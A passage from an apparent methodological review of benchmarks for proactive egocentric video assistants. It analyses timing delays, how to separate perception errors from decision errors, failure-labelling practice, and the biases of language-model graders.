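The delay in starting a tool is harder to explain by the frame rate. The median delay ranges from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds across groups of models, and 67% to 93% of the starts are late. The average timing error is 2.07 seconds for notifications and 3.02 seconds for tools. The error is larger for tools in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task that have results for both.

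This comparison comes close to separating recognition from decision. Both conditions use the same clips and frames, so an event is equally visible in each, and a longer delay suggests that the models are slower to decide to start a tool or have trouble with the tool call. But each average covers only the events that the model matched in that condition. If a model notifies the wearer about easy and hard events but starts tools only for the hard ones, its average delay will be longer for tools even if it decides just as quickly. The comparison should use only events that the same model matched in both conditions.

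ProactEgoMem and P³IBench both use the video clock, so they leave out computing time. *Persistent Memory for Real-World Egocentric Streaming Video Assistants* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures that time separately. Its benchmark, APM-Bench, divides recordings from EgoLife and a kitchen dataset into sessions with gaps of hours or days, and tests whether an assistant can use information from earlier sessions. In one condition, the model replays the earlier videos whenever it has to respond. In another, it reads summaries that it wrote at the end of each session.

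Gemini 3.6 Flash took an average of 45.7 seconds to complete a response with the videos and 14.6 seconds with the summaries. Response time doesn't affect its score, because the benchmark prompts it for a decision at fixed moments and waits for the answer. In a sample annotation for a reminder, the ideal period for speaking lasts one second, so on a real device the model would miss it with either input.

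Computing delays can also accumulate. OASIS, one of the specialised memory systems, needed 1.22 seconds of processing per second of video. At this speed, it would finish processing ten minutes of live video more than two minutes late. It could then recognise every cue and still offer the timetable after the woman had left the stop.

### Which parts share the same moments

Tracing a failure requires a score for perception and a score for the response at the same moment. The four benchmarks differ in how close they come to this. (Their scores measure different things and can't be compared with one another.)

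| Benchmark | Size | Tested | Best result | Perception and response at the same moments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoServe | About 3,400 occasions, 128 hours | Two models and one agent | F1 of 8.0% | No separate perception score |
| P³IBench | 533 items, 429 videos | 12 models | PRS-B of 46.6 | No, different videos |
| ProactEgoMem | 400 clips, 1,500 questions | 13 models | F1 of 19.0% for everyday notifications | Partly, through later questions |
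| APM-Bench | 2,719 items, 549 sessions | Six video models, eight memory systems, one baseline without memory | 47.1 out of 100 for responses | Only in one task |

Gong and colleagues criticise earlier systems for conflating detecting an event with deciding to intervene. EgoMemo has an explicit decision step, but EgoServe scores only the final offer, so its scores don't separate detection errors from decision errors. Because EgoMemo captions every clip before it decides, someone could read the captions for a sample of missed safety alerts and count how many mention the hazard. This would reveal errors in the captions, but not cases where the reasoning model overlooked a detail in them.

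P³IBench tests perception, prediction and intervention in separate tasks, each with different material. The perception tasks use first-person recordings and videos of tracked objects, the prediction tasks use dashcam and crime footage, and the intervention task uses recordings of people acting out scripts with deliberate mistakes. GPT-5.6-Luna, the best model, has a PRS-B of 24.6 for events, 74.6 for accidents and 29.9 for interventions. A dashcam collision may be easier to recognise than someone washing plates, so these scores don't show that the model predicts better than it perceives.

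The same problem affects the response times. GPT-5.6-Luna's first reply typically came 24.7 seconds after an event in the perception task, but only 2.2 seconds after an intervention was due. These figures don't support Cui and colleagues' suggestion that slow perception of events also delays predictions and interventions, and they exclude periods without a reply. A delay also can't be longer than the period it is measured in, so the tasks may differ only because their periods have different lengths.

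Silence also affects scores differently across tasks. A model that never replied during the annotated periods scored 0 on accidents but 26.0 on watching for objects that disappear, even though its perception was no better on that task. It apparently earned those points because no reply was due in some of the videos.

The questions in ProactEgoMem concern the same events as the actions. After the clip ends, a model answers them from evenly spaced frames, from the frames the agent chose to keep, or from the correct part of the video. In 34 of 36 combinations of model and task, accuracy was at least 20 points higher with the correct part than with the agent's own frames. If the model that ran as the agent can read a label in the correct part of the video but never started recording it, the failure lies in noticing the label unprompted or in deciding to record it.

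However, these later questions don't show when recognition happened. They also show the model what to look for, and the correct part of the video may include frames that came after the agent should have acted.

Liao and colleagues call detection the main bottleneck because the models' closing messages were correct for 87.8% of the tool uses that matched an event. "Detection" here means that the agent acted, so the agent may have perceived an event that was counted as missed. The 87.8% also excludes missed events, which may have been the hardest to see.

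Most of APM-Bench's perception questions are separate items, 716 in all, set at different moments from its 3,768 tests of whether to respond. The exception is a task in which the user asks a multiple-choice question at the start of a session, before the video contains the answer, and the assistant must stay silent until the evidence appears and then choose the right option. Gemini 3.6 Flash, using the earlier videos, chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 63.8% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of moment. The figure fell to 54.2% when speaking also required the correct option. The silent moments are the same in both averages, so Gemini must have spoken at the right time but given the wrong answer on about 19% of the occasions when an answer was due. These are probably perception errors, but a score for timing alone would have counted them as successes.

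### Registered and inferred triggers

Four other tasks in APM-Bench differ in whether the user has said what help they want. In two, the user has registered a condition and a reminder, either in the same session or in an earlier one. In the other two, the agent must judge for itself whether an earlier experience is useful now, or whether the user needs guidance on a task continued from an earlier session.

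The table shows Gemini 3.6 Flash's results with the earlier videos. The score combines the decision with a language model's grade of the agent's response or its reason for staying silent. The decision column averages the agent's accuracy at moments when it should speak and its accuracy at moments when it should stay silent, so an agent that always speaks gets 50%. The last column shows the score of a baseline, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B with only the four latest frames.

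| Task | Trigger | Score | Right decision (%) | Quality after a right decision | Score without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the same session | Registered | 73.6 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 30.2 |
| Reminder in a later session | Registered | 61.8 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 32.1 |
| Help from past experience | Inferred | 26.5 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 26.5 |
| Guidance on a continuing task | Inferred | 25.6 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 22.6 |

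The second and third rows are the best pair to compare, because both tasks depend on earlier sessions and their instructions have nearly the same wording. Gemini scores 35 points higher when the user has specified the condition and the reminder. Without this information, its decisions are hardly better than those of an agent that always speaks, and it scores the same as a small model with almost no video.

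Decision accuracy and response quality contribute about equally to the difference in score between the reminder task and the inferred task. The score is roughly decision accuracy multiplied by response quality, so the inferred task's score would rise from about 27 to 41 if either factor matched that of the reminder task.

Part of the 35-point difference could come from perception as well as from the difficulty of judging whether help is useful. A registered condition tells the agent what to look for. If the user has asked for a reminder when she opens the fridge, the agent can check every frame for a fridge. Without the request, the fridge is one of many objects in the kitchen, and the agent may never detect that she opened it.

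Registered reminders and help from past experience also rely on memory differently. The agent receives the registration as text, but it usually has to find the earlier experience in a video. Four fifths of the registrations come from the session immediately before, compared with 54% of the earliest evidence for help from past experience. For 41% of the past-experience items, the agent has to combine at least two pieces of evidence. When Gemini used its own summaries instead of the videos, its score for reminders from earlier sessions fell from 61.8 to 51.0, so even a registered request depends on how the agent remembers it.

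Whether the condition for a reminder has occurred is mostly a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a suggestion in the kitchen is welcome. Two annotators agreed closely on 300 questions from the whole benchmark, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.868. Huang and colleagues don't report kappa for the inferred tasks alone or how well people do on them. If people also scored 60 on those tasks, Gemini's score of 26.5 would look less poor.

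A control experiment suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. On 366 items, Huang and colleagues gave three systems only the necessary evidence from the past. Scores for questions about earlier sessions rose by 20 to 31 points. Scores for responses rose less and stayed between 29 and 52, so the systems had trouble even when they didn't have to search for the evidence. But the evidence was still video, which they could misread, and the result combines registered and inferred tasks. Separate results for each type of task would show whether the 35-point difference shrinks when memory is no longer a problem.

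A cleaner contrast would use the same moments for every condition. For the missed bus, the experimenter could run the agent three times, with any extra text at the start of the current session:

- without extra text;
- with a note that the wearer may encounter buses arriving and leaving;
- with her request to hear the next departure if she misses her bus.

If the agent responds correctly 30%, 45% and 75% of the time in the three conditions, naming what to watch for adds 15 points and stating the wish adds another 30. The note may also hint that buses matter, so the 15 points can't be attributed to perception alone. But the conditions no longer differ in memory, footage or difficulty. The experimenter should also include moments when the wearer catches the bus, because the request might simply make the agent speak more often.

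### Asking the agent what it sees

The most direct test is to pause the run when help is due and ask the agent what is happening. The experimenter copies everything the agent has received so far, adds the question to the copy, and records the answer. The original run then continues without the question. Many agents keep their earlier inputs and outputs, so if "Is the bus leaving?" stayed in the history, it would direct the agent's attention to the bus and suggest that the bus was important.

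Suppose help is due 200 times and the agent stays silent on 110 of those occasions. In the copied runs, it picks the right description of the bus from four options in 80 of the 110 cases. After a correction for random guessing, this means it recognised the departure about 70 times, so roughly 70 of the silences were decision errors and 40 were perception errors. Asking the same question at quiet moments would show whether the agent reports departing buses that aren't there.

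The copy has to include the agent's full history, because the history can impair perception. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised current actions in APM-Bench 56.4% of the time when it received only the four latest frames, but 45.5% when it also had the videos of earlier sessions. Its accuracy at reading text fell from 73.5% to 62.7%. A perception test on a short clip would therefore overestimate how well the agent perceives when it has a long history.

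The wording of the question also affects the result. A specific question can make the agent find a bus that it would otherwise have ignored. With an open question, such as "What is happening?", the agent may notice the bus but leave it out of its answer. It makes sense to ask each question in a separate copy and treat the specific question's result as an upper estimate of what the agent noticed and the open question's result as a lower one. If the agent reports the departure only when asked specifically, the failure is in attention, which the definitions of perception and decision errors don't clearly classify as either.

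Adding "I can't tell" to the options reduces guessing, but results then also depend on how sure the agent must be before it picks another answer. HERMES, one of the memory systems in APM-Bench, answered 38% of 260 four-option questions correctly. Huang and colleagues then limited its history and added an option for insufficient evidence. HERMES answered 8% of the questions correctly when the evidence was still available, and chose the new option on 91% of those whose evidence was missing. An agent that chooses "I can't tell" this readily would seem to perceive much less than it does.

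Repeating the question also shows when an agent recognised the event. The experimenter can question a copy of the agent at every second from five seconds before the bus leaves to 15 seconds after, and find the first time from which the answers remain correct. This would be eight seconds after the bus leaves for the agent that is slow to recognise and one second after for the cautious agent, although both send the message at ten seconds. With 200 occasions, this takes about 4,200 extra answers. That is a lot of computing for a model that replays hours of video, but annotators only have to write the options for each cue, not describe the recordings.

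Mangla's study of telephone agents included such a question about the audible cue, separately from the action. The main results of the four video benchmarks include no such question at the moments when help is due.

*Pro²Assist* comes closer, because its evaluation reports separate accuracies for the current step of a task, the progress within that step, and the decision to help. Progress matters for timing. In the paper's tea-making example, tilting a cup to pour looks much like lifting it afterwards, but only the second means the wearer will soon need the next instruction. An assistant that confuses them will speak too early or too late because of a perception error. Compared with the best alternatives, Pro²Assist improved accuracy by 25.2% for steps, 21.6% for progress and 15.1% for the decision to help. These averages don't show whether its wrong decisions coincided with errors about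 the step or progress. Where a moment has all three labels, its designers could count how often they did from their existing predictions.

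## Error labels and graders that can misperceive too

Questioning copies of a run requires access to the agent and thousands of extra answers. Researchers more often take a sample of failures, read the agent's output alongside the recording, and assign each failure to a cause. This works on finished runs, even after a company has retired the model, but each label is a judgement about what happened inside the agent.

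### How to label a sample of failures

The labeling rules should be written down before anyone reads a failure, and they should cover doubtful cases. For example, if the agent at the bus stop stays silent and its output doesn't mention the bus, the label should be "unclear".

At least two raters should label the failures independently, and the paper should report how well they agree. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 failures, and each assigns 70 to perception. They would agree on 58 by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is much weaker agreement than 80% suggests. Raters should also watch the clip and write down the cue before they read the agent's explanation, because a fluent explanation can persuade them. *EgoMemReason* describes a similar precaution, in which an auditor answers each test question without consulting the proposed answer and then compares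 the two.

A failure can have several causes, so the form should allow several labels. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for diagnosing systems of cooperating agents, has a model check each type of error as a separate claim about the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instead prompts the model to identify the single critical step, preferring the first one where the agent could have proceeded correctly but didn't.

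Raters should label successes as well as failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that faulty verification, one type in a well-known list of failure types, also appears frequently in successful runs. If captions omit the street sign in 40% of the failures and 40% of the successes, the omission probably doesn't explain the failures.

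Error labels can be doubtful even when several annotators agree on them. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failures of multi-agent systems for which annotators had agreed on one decisive step. They considered 14 of the 29 labels uncertain, and in seven of those they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the system had made several attempts at the task, each of which could contain its own decisive error. In five, the fault lay between two agents, for instance when one gave an impossible instruction and the other did something unrelated. A fault can also lie between a reasoning model and a captioning model in this way.

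### Two published breakdowns

*Ego2Web* and *EgoMemReason* both include a hand-labeled breakdown of failures, but neither reports how many people assigned the labels or how often they agreed. The table gives rough 95% confidence intervals, based on 50 failures for the web tasks and 60 for the questions about week-long video.

| Benchmark | Cause | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ego2Web* | Wrong object | 36% | 24–50% |
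| | Confused order or action | 18% | 10–31% |
| | Right object, but information not found on the web | 16% | 8–29% |
| | Similar but incorrect result | 12% | 6–24% |
| | Other | 18% | 10–31% |
| *EgoMemReason* | Misread visual detail | 28% | 19–41% |
| | Missed visual information | 32% | 21–44% |
| | Reasoning error | 32% | 21–44% |
| | Correct reasoning, wrong answer | 8% | 4–18% |

It isn't clear what the percentages are shares of. *Ego2Web* describes a random sample of 50 tasks and says the researchers inspected every failure. An agent that succeeds about half the time would fail only about 25 of these tasks, but no number of failures below 50 produces the reported percentages, so the sample probably consisted of 50 failures. We also can't convert the percentages into shares of all tasks, because the analysis names a Gemini-3.1 agent while the main results list only Gemini-3-Flash.

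*EgoMemReason* sampled 100 questions and inspected Gemini-3-Flash's failures. At the model's accuracy of 39.6%, about 60 of the 100 answers would be wrong. The reported shares of 28%, 32%, 32% and 8% are consistent with 60 failures, split 17, 19, 19 and 5, but also with 100 failures. With 100 failures, the interval for the 32% shares would narrow to 24–42%.

Most of the rankings are uncertain because the samples are so small. *EgoMemReason* calls reasoning errors and missed information the dominant failures, but among the 60 failures, each of these has only two more cases than misread details. In the web tasks, wrong objects caused twice as many failures as confused order (18 against 9), but even a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in eight samples if the two causes were equally common.

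The categories also don't match the split between perception and decision errors. Wrong objects and confused order are perception errors and make up 54% of the web failures (interval 40–67%). A similar but incorrect result could be either kind of error, because the agent may have misread the package label or read it correctly and accepted a near match. "Other" includes misunderstood instructions, too many steps and websites that blocked the agent.

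A single error label can omit some of the causes of a failure. In one *Ego2Web* example, the agent had to find the second sauce a shopper picked up and report its package size in fluid ounces. It wrongly chose a mustard, then reported that errors on the Walmart site had kept it from confirming the size. *Ego2Web* attributes the failure to two causes, temporal misunderstanding and failed retrieval, and the website's errors could be a third, so the agent might have failed even if it had identified the right sauce. Yet the published shares for the error types add up to 100%, so each failure apparently received only one label.

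### What the labels can hide

Labelling only the earliest error hides later ones and overstates how much better perception would help. In the earlier example with p = 0.7, r = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the agent fails 35 of 100 items, 21 of them after missing the cue. A rater who labels the first error would attribute those 21, or 60% of the failures, to perception. But accurate perception would reduce the failures by only 15, or 43%. The agent would still fail about four of the 21, and it would also fail about two of the nine items it had guessed correctly after missing the cue. Those nine items also contain perception errors, but a rater would find them only by sampling successes.

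The agent's explanation can mislead a rater because it may not describe what caused the decision. In 8% of the failures in *EgoMemReason*, the reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong, so the written reasoning evidently didn't determine the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the agent's behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen-3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its accuracy fell by roughly a third. Labels based on such reasoning would describe an agent that fails more often than the one in the main results.

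Omissions in an agent's description are harder to interpret than errors. If the agent writes "the user is waiting at a shelter, no help needed" and doesn't mention the bus, it may not have seen the bus, may have judged it irrelevant or may have left it out for brevity. The raters for *EgoMemReason* had a category for missed information, but the frame containing the information may never have reached the model. Gemini-3-Flash scored its 39.6% using 512 frames spread evenly over the video up to the question. Over 40 hours of video, those frames are almost five minutes apart. A rater can check whether the input included the relevant moment and should record the answer separately.

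Text pipelines make this check easier. The researchers also labelled 100 failures of SiLVR, a system that answers questions from captions, by reading the text it had retrieved. They attributed 35% to retrieval that missed the evidence, 30% to perception, 32% to reasoning and 3% to an answer that didn't match the reasoning.

### Rerunning a labelled failure with the cue supplied

A label is a prediction about what would have happened without the error. If the agent failed because it missed the departing bus, it should succeed once it knows about the bus. To test this, the experimenter restores the run to the moment before the decision, supplies the cue, and lets the agent continue. Editing the written record isn't enough. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search documents step by step, points out that an edited record can't show whether the agent would recover from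 a fault or carry it forward.

The test needs an unedited rerun for comparison, because some failures will disappear on their own. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier method that pairs each changed action with a rerun of the original one. As with oracle descriptions, the experimenter also needs a third run with the cue deleted from the text. Suppose an experimenter reruns 40 failures of each type several times and counts how often the agent now helps correctly:

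| Label | Unedited | Description without the cue | Description with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| Decision error | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The cue adds 55 points for the failures that the raters blamed on perception and 10 for the others, so the labels are mostly right. The agent still fails with the cue in 30% of the reruns in the first row, which suggests decision errors that the labels don't show. If the cue had helped equally in both rows, the labels would have been useless for deciding what to repair. As in an oracle run, the descriptions should include ordinary details around the cue.

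*EgoMemReason* includes a similar test for the benchmark as a whole. When Gemini-3-Flash received only the clips with the necessary evidence, its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 67.2%. The net gain equals 46% of its original failures, but the raters attributed only 32% to missed information, so the clips must also have helped with other failures. Perhaps they showed details more clearly or left less irrelevant video to reason about. Counting the repaired failures under each label would show which kinds of failure the clips helped with.

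Restoring a run exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved data left out the position in the random number sequence. The final score was the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Recorded video is easier to restore because it stays the same whatever the agent does, but the live websites in *Ego2Web* can change between runs.

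A successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired part was at fault. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each turn the same failure into a success. A better caption might get the woman her timetable, but so might an instruction to offer one whenever a wearer runs towards a bus stop. That instruction would work even if the agent never detects the bus, and it would also produce unwanted timetables for people who catch their bus. Reruns can also leave the cause uncertain. Ma and colleagues could confirm or refute only 30% to 60% of their suspected causes, depending on the tasks.

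### Graders need perception too

Grading a proactive agent requires knowing what happened in the scene. A human grader can watch the clip, but benchmarks often use a language model, which depends on the evidence it receives.

Veerabadran and colleagues measured how much this evidence matters. Seven models each suggested a goal for the same recording, and people who had watched the video rated every suggestion as very relevant, borderline or irrelevant. For each of the 21 pairs of suggestions, the researchers compared the grader's ranking with that of two human raters. They used a third rater to measure agreement between people.

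| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Similarity between suggested and reference goal, without a language model | 59.5% |
| Language model with machine descriptions of the video | 63.0% |
| Choice of the most similar multiple-choice option | 67.8% |
| Language model with script cues and reference goal | 76.8% |
| Third human rater | 75.2% |

The language model with machine descriptions scored 12 points below the human rater and hardly better than a formula that compares the wording of two goals. It gained 13.8 points when it was given script cues and the reference goal, which provided both accurate facts and knowledge of a good answer. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the reference goal generally helped, so perception errors in the descriptions probably explain only part of the difference.

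The 76.8% doesn't mean that a language model judges these scenes as well as a person, because the human raters had only the video, while the model had the facts from the script and didn't need to perceive anything. Unscripted recordings come with no such facts unless somebody writes them down. The scoring was also lenient about ties. If the grader rated two suggestions equally, this counted as agreement when at least one of the two raters had done the same. The test used the same subset of recordings as the multiple-choice comparison of people and models, so it didn't check the grader on goals that depend on phone data or the wearer's history.

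For the web tasks, the grader receives the instruction, the agent's actions and selected screenshots. An earlier method, WebJudge, used only these, so it could verify that the agent had opened a page for mustard but not that the shopper had picked up mustard. *Ego2Web* adds annotated frames from the video. Average agreement with the majority of three people rose from 78.4% to 84.0% with GPT-4o as the grader, and from 76.1% to 80.8% with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The *Ego2Web* prompt also tells the grader to mark a task as failed when in doubt, which may explain part of the gain if the earlier prompt was less strict.

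These agreement rates overstate how well the graders judge, because the agents fail so often. A grader that marked every task as failed would agree with people 62% of the time on average. *Ego2Web* acknowledges that frequent failure inflates agreement for the Claude agents. GPT-4o's grades matched people's on 86.0% of the tasks for Claude 3.7 but only 80.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.61 for both.

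It is more useful to count wrongly passed and wrongly failed tasks separately. For Gemini-3-Flash with raw video, people counted 58.6% of the 500 tasks as successes, the Gemini-2.5-Pro grader counted 48.2%, and the two agreed on 78.0%. These figures imply that the grader failed 81 of the 293 real successes and passed 29 of the 207 real failures, so it passed 72% of the successes and 14% of the failures. If it made errors at these rates in every run, a true difference of 10 points between two runs would appear as about 6 points.

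This correction can't be applied directly to oracle gaps or input ablations, because a grader's error rates may change with the agent's input. The same grader gave the agent without video a success rate of only 4.4%, so it can't have passed 14% of that agent's failures. Researchers therefore have to check the grader against human judgments separately in each condition.

### When the grader shares the agent's mistake

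A grader that relies on the agent's own captions can't detect errors in them. Suppose the caption says that a bus is arriving when it is leaving. The agent tells the user that her bus is here, and the grader marks this as correct because it uses the same caption. The grader would also mark as wrong a response from another agent that recognised the bus was leaving and suggested the next one.

Across a benchmark, such errors can reverse the results. Suppose the captions are wrong about the cue in 20 of 100 clips. Agent A always responds correctly to what its caption says, so its true score is 80. Agent B works from the video and responds correctly in 95% of clips, whether or not the caption is right. A grader that uses agent A's captions would give A 100 and B about 76. If A then received oracle descriptions, it would respond correctly in all 100 clips, but the grader would still reject the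 20 responses that contradict the captions. The measured oracle gap would be −20 points instead of the true 20.

Veerabadran and colleagues gave their grader descriptions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B, two of the models they tested on the benchmark. Another model merged the two descriptions and kept only what they had in common. This removes details that only one model invented, but it also removes facts that only one noticed and keeps errors that both made. Nobody has measured whether the grader favoured suggestions based on these shared errors. The version with script cues and the reference goal avoids the problem because its facts come from the script.

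A grader may make the same mistakes as an agent even if it never reads the agent's captions, because related models may misread the same images. In the web tasks, GPT-4o as the grader counted fewer successes than people did for five of the six agents, but more for the agent built on GPT-4.1 (47.6% against 44.4%). Shared perception errors could explain this, since both models work from still frames. However, Gemini-2.5-Pro as the grader rated the Gemini agent 10.4 points lower than people did, the largest shortfall of the six.

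Reference answers can contain the same kind of mistake. For *EgoMemReason*, GPT-5 wrote captions of the videos and GPT-5.2 used them to write questions and answers. People then rejected 41.8% of these questions and left 11.0% unchanged. Of the questions they kept, 70.4% needed substantial changes to the answer or options. Without this review, an agent that relied on similar captions could have scored points for repeating the same errors.

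A benchmark's designers can test whether its grader shares the agent's mistakes by having people grade a sample that includes clips with correct and incorrect captions. These people should work from the recordings, without seeing the captions. If the benchmark's grader wrongly passes 5% of the agent's failures when the captions are correct and 40% when they are incorrect, it is rewarding the agent's misperceptions.
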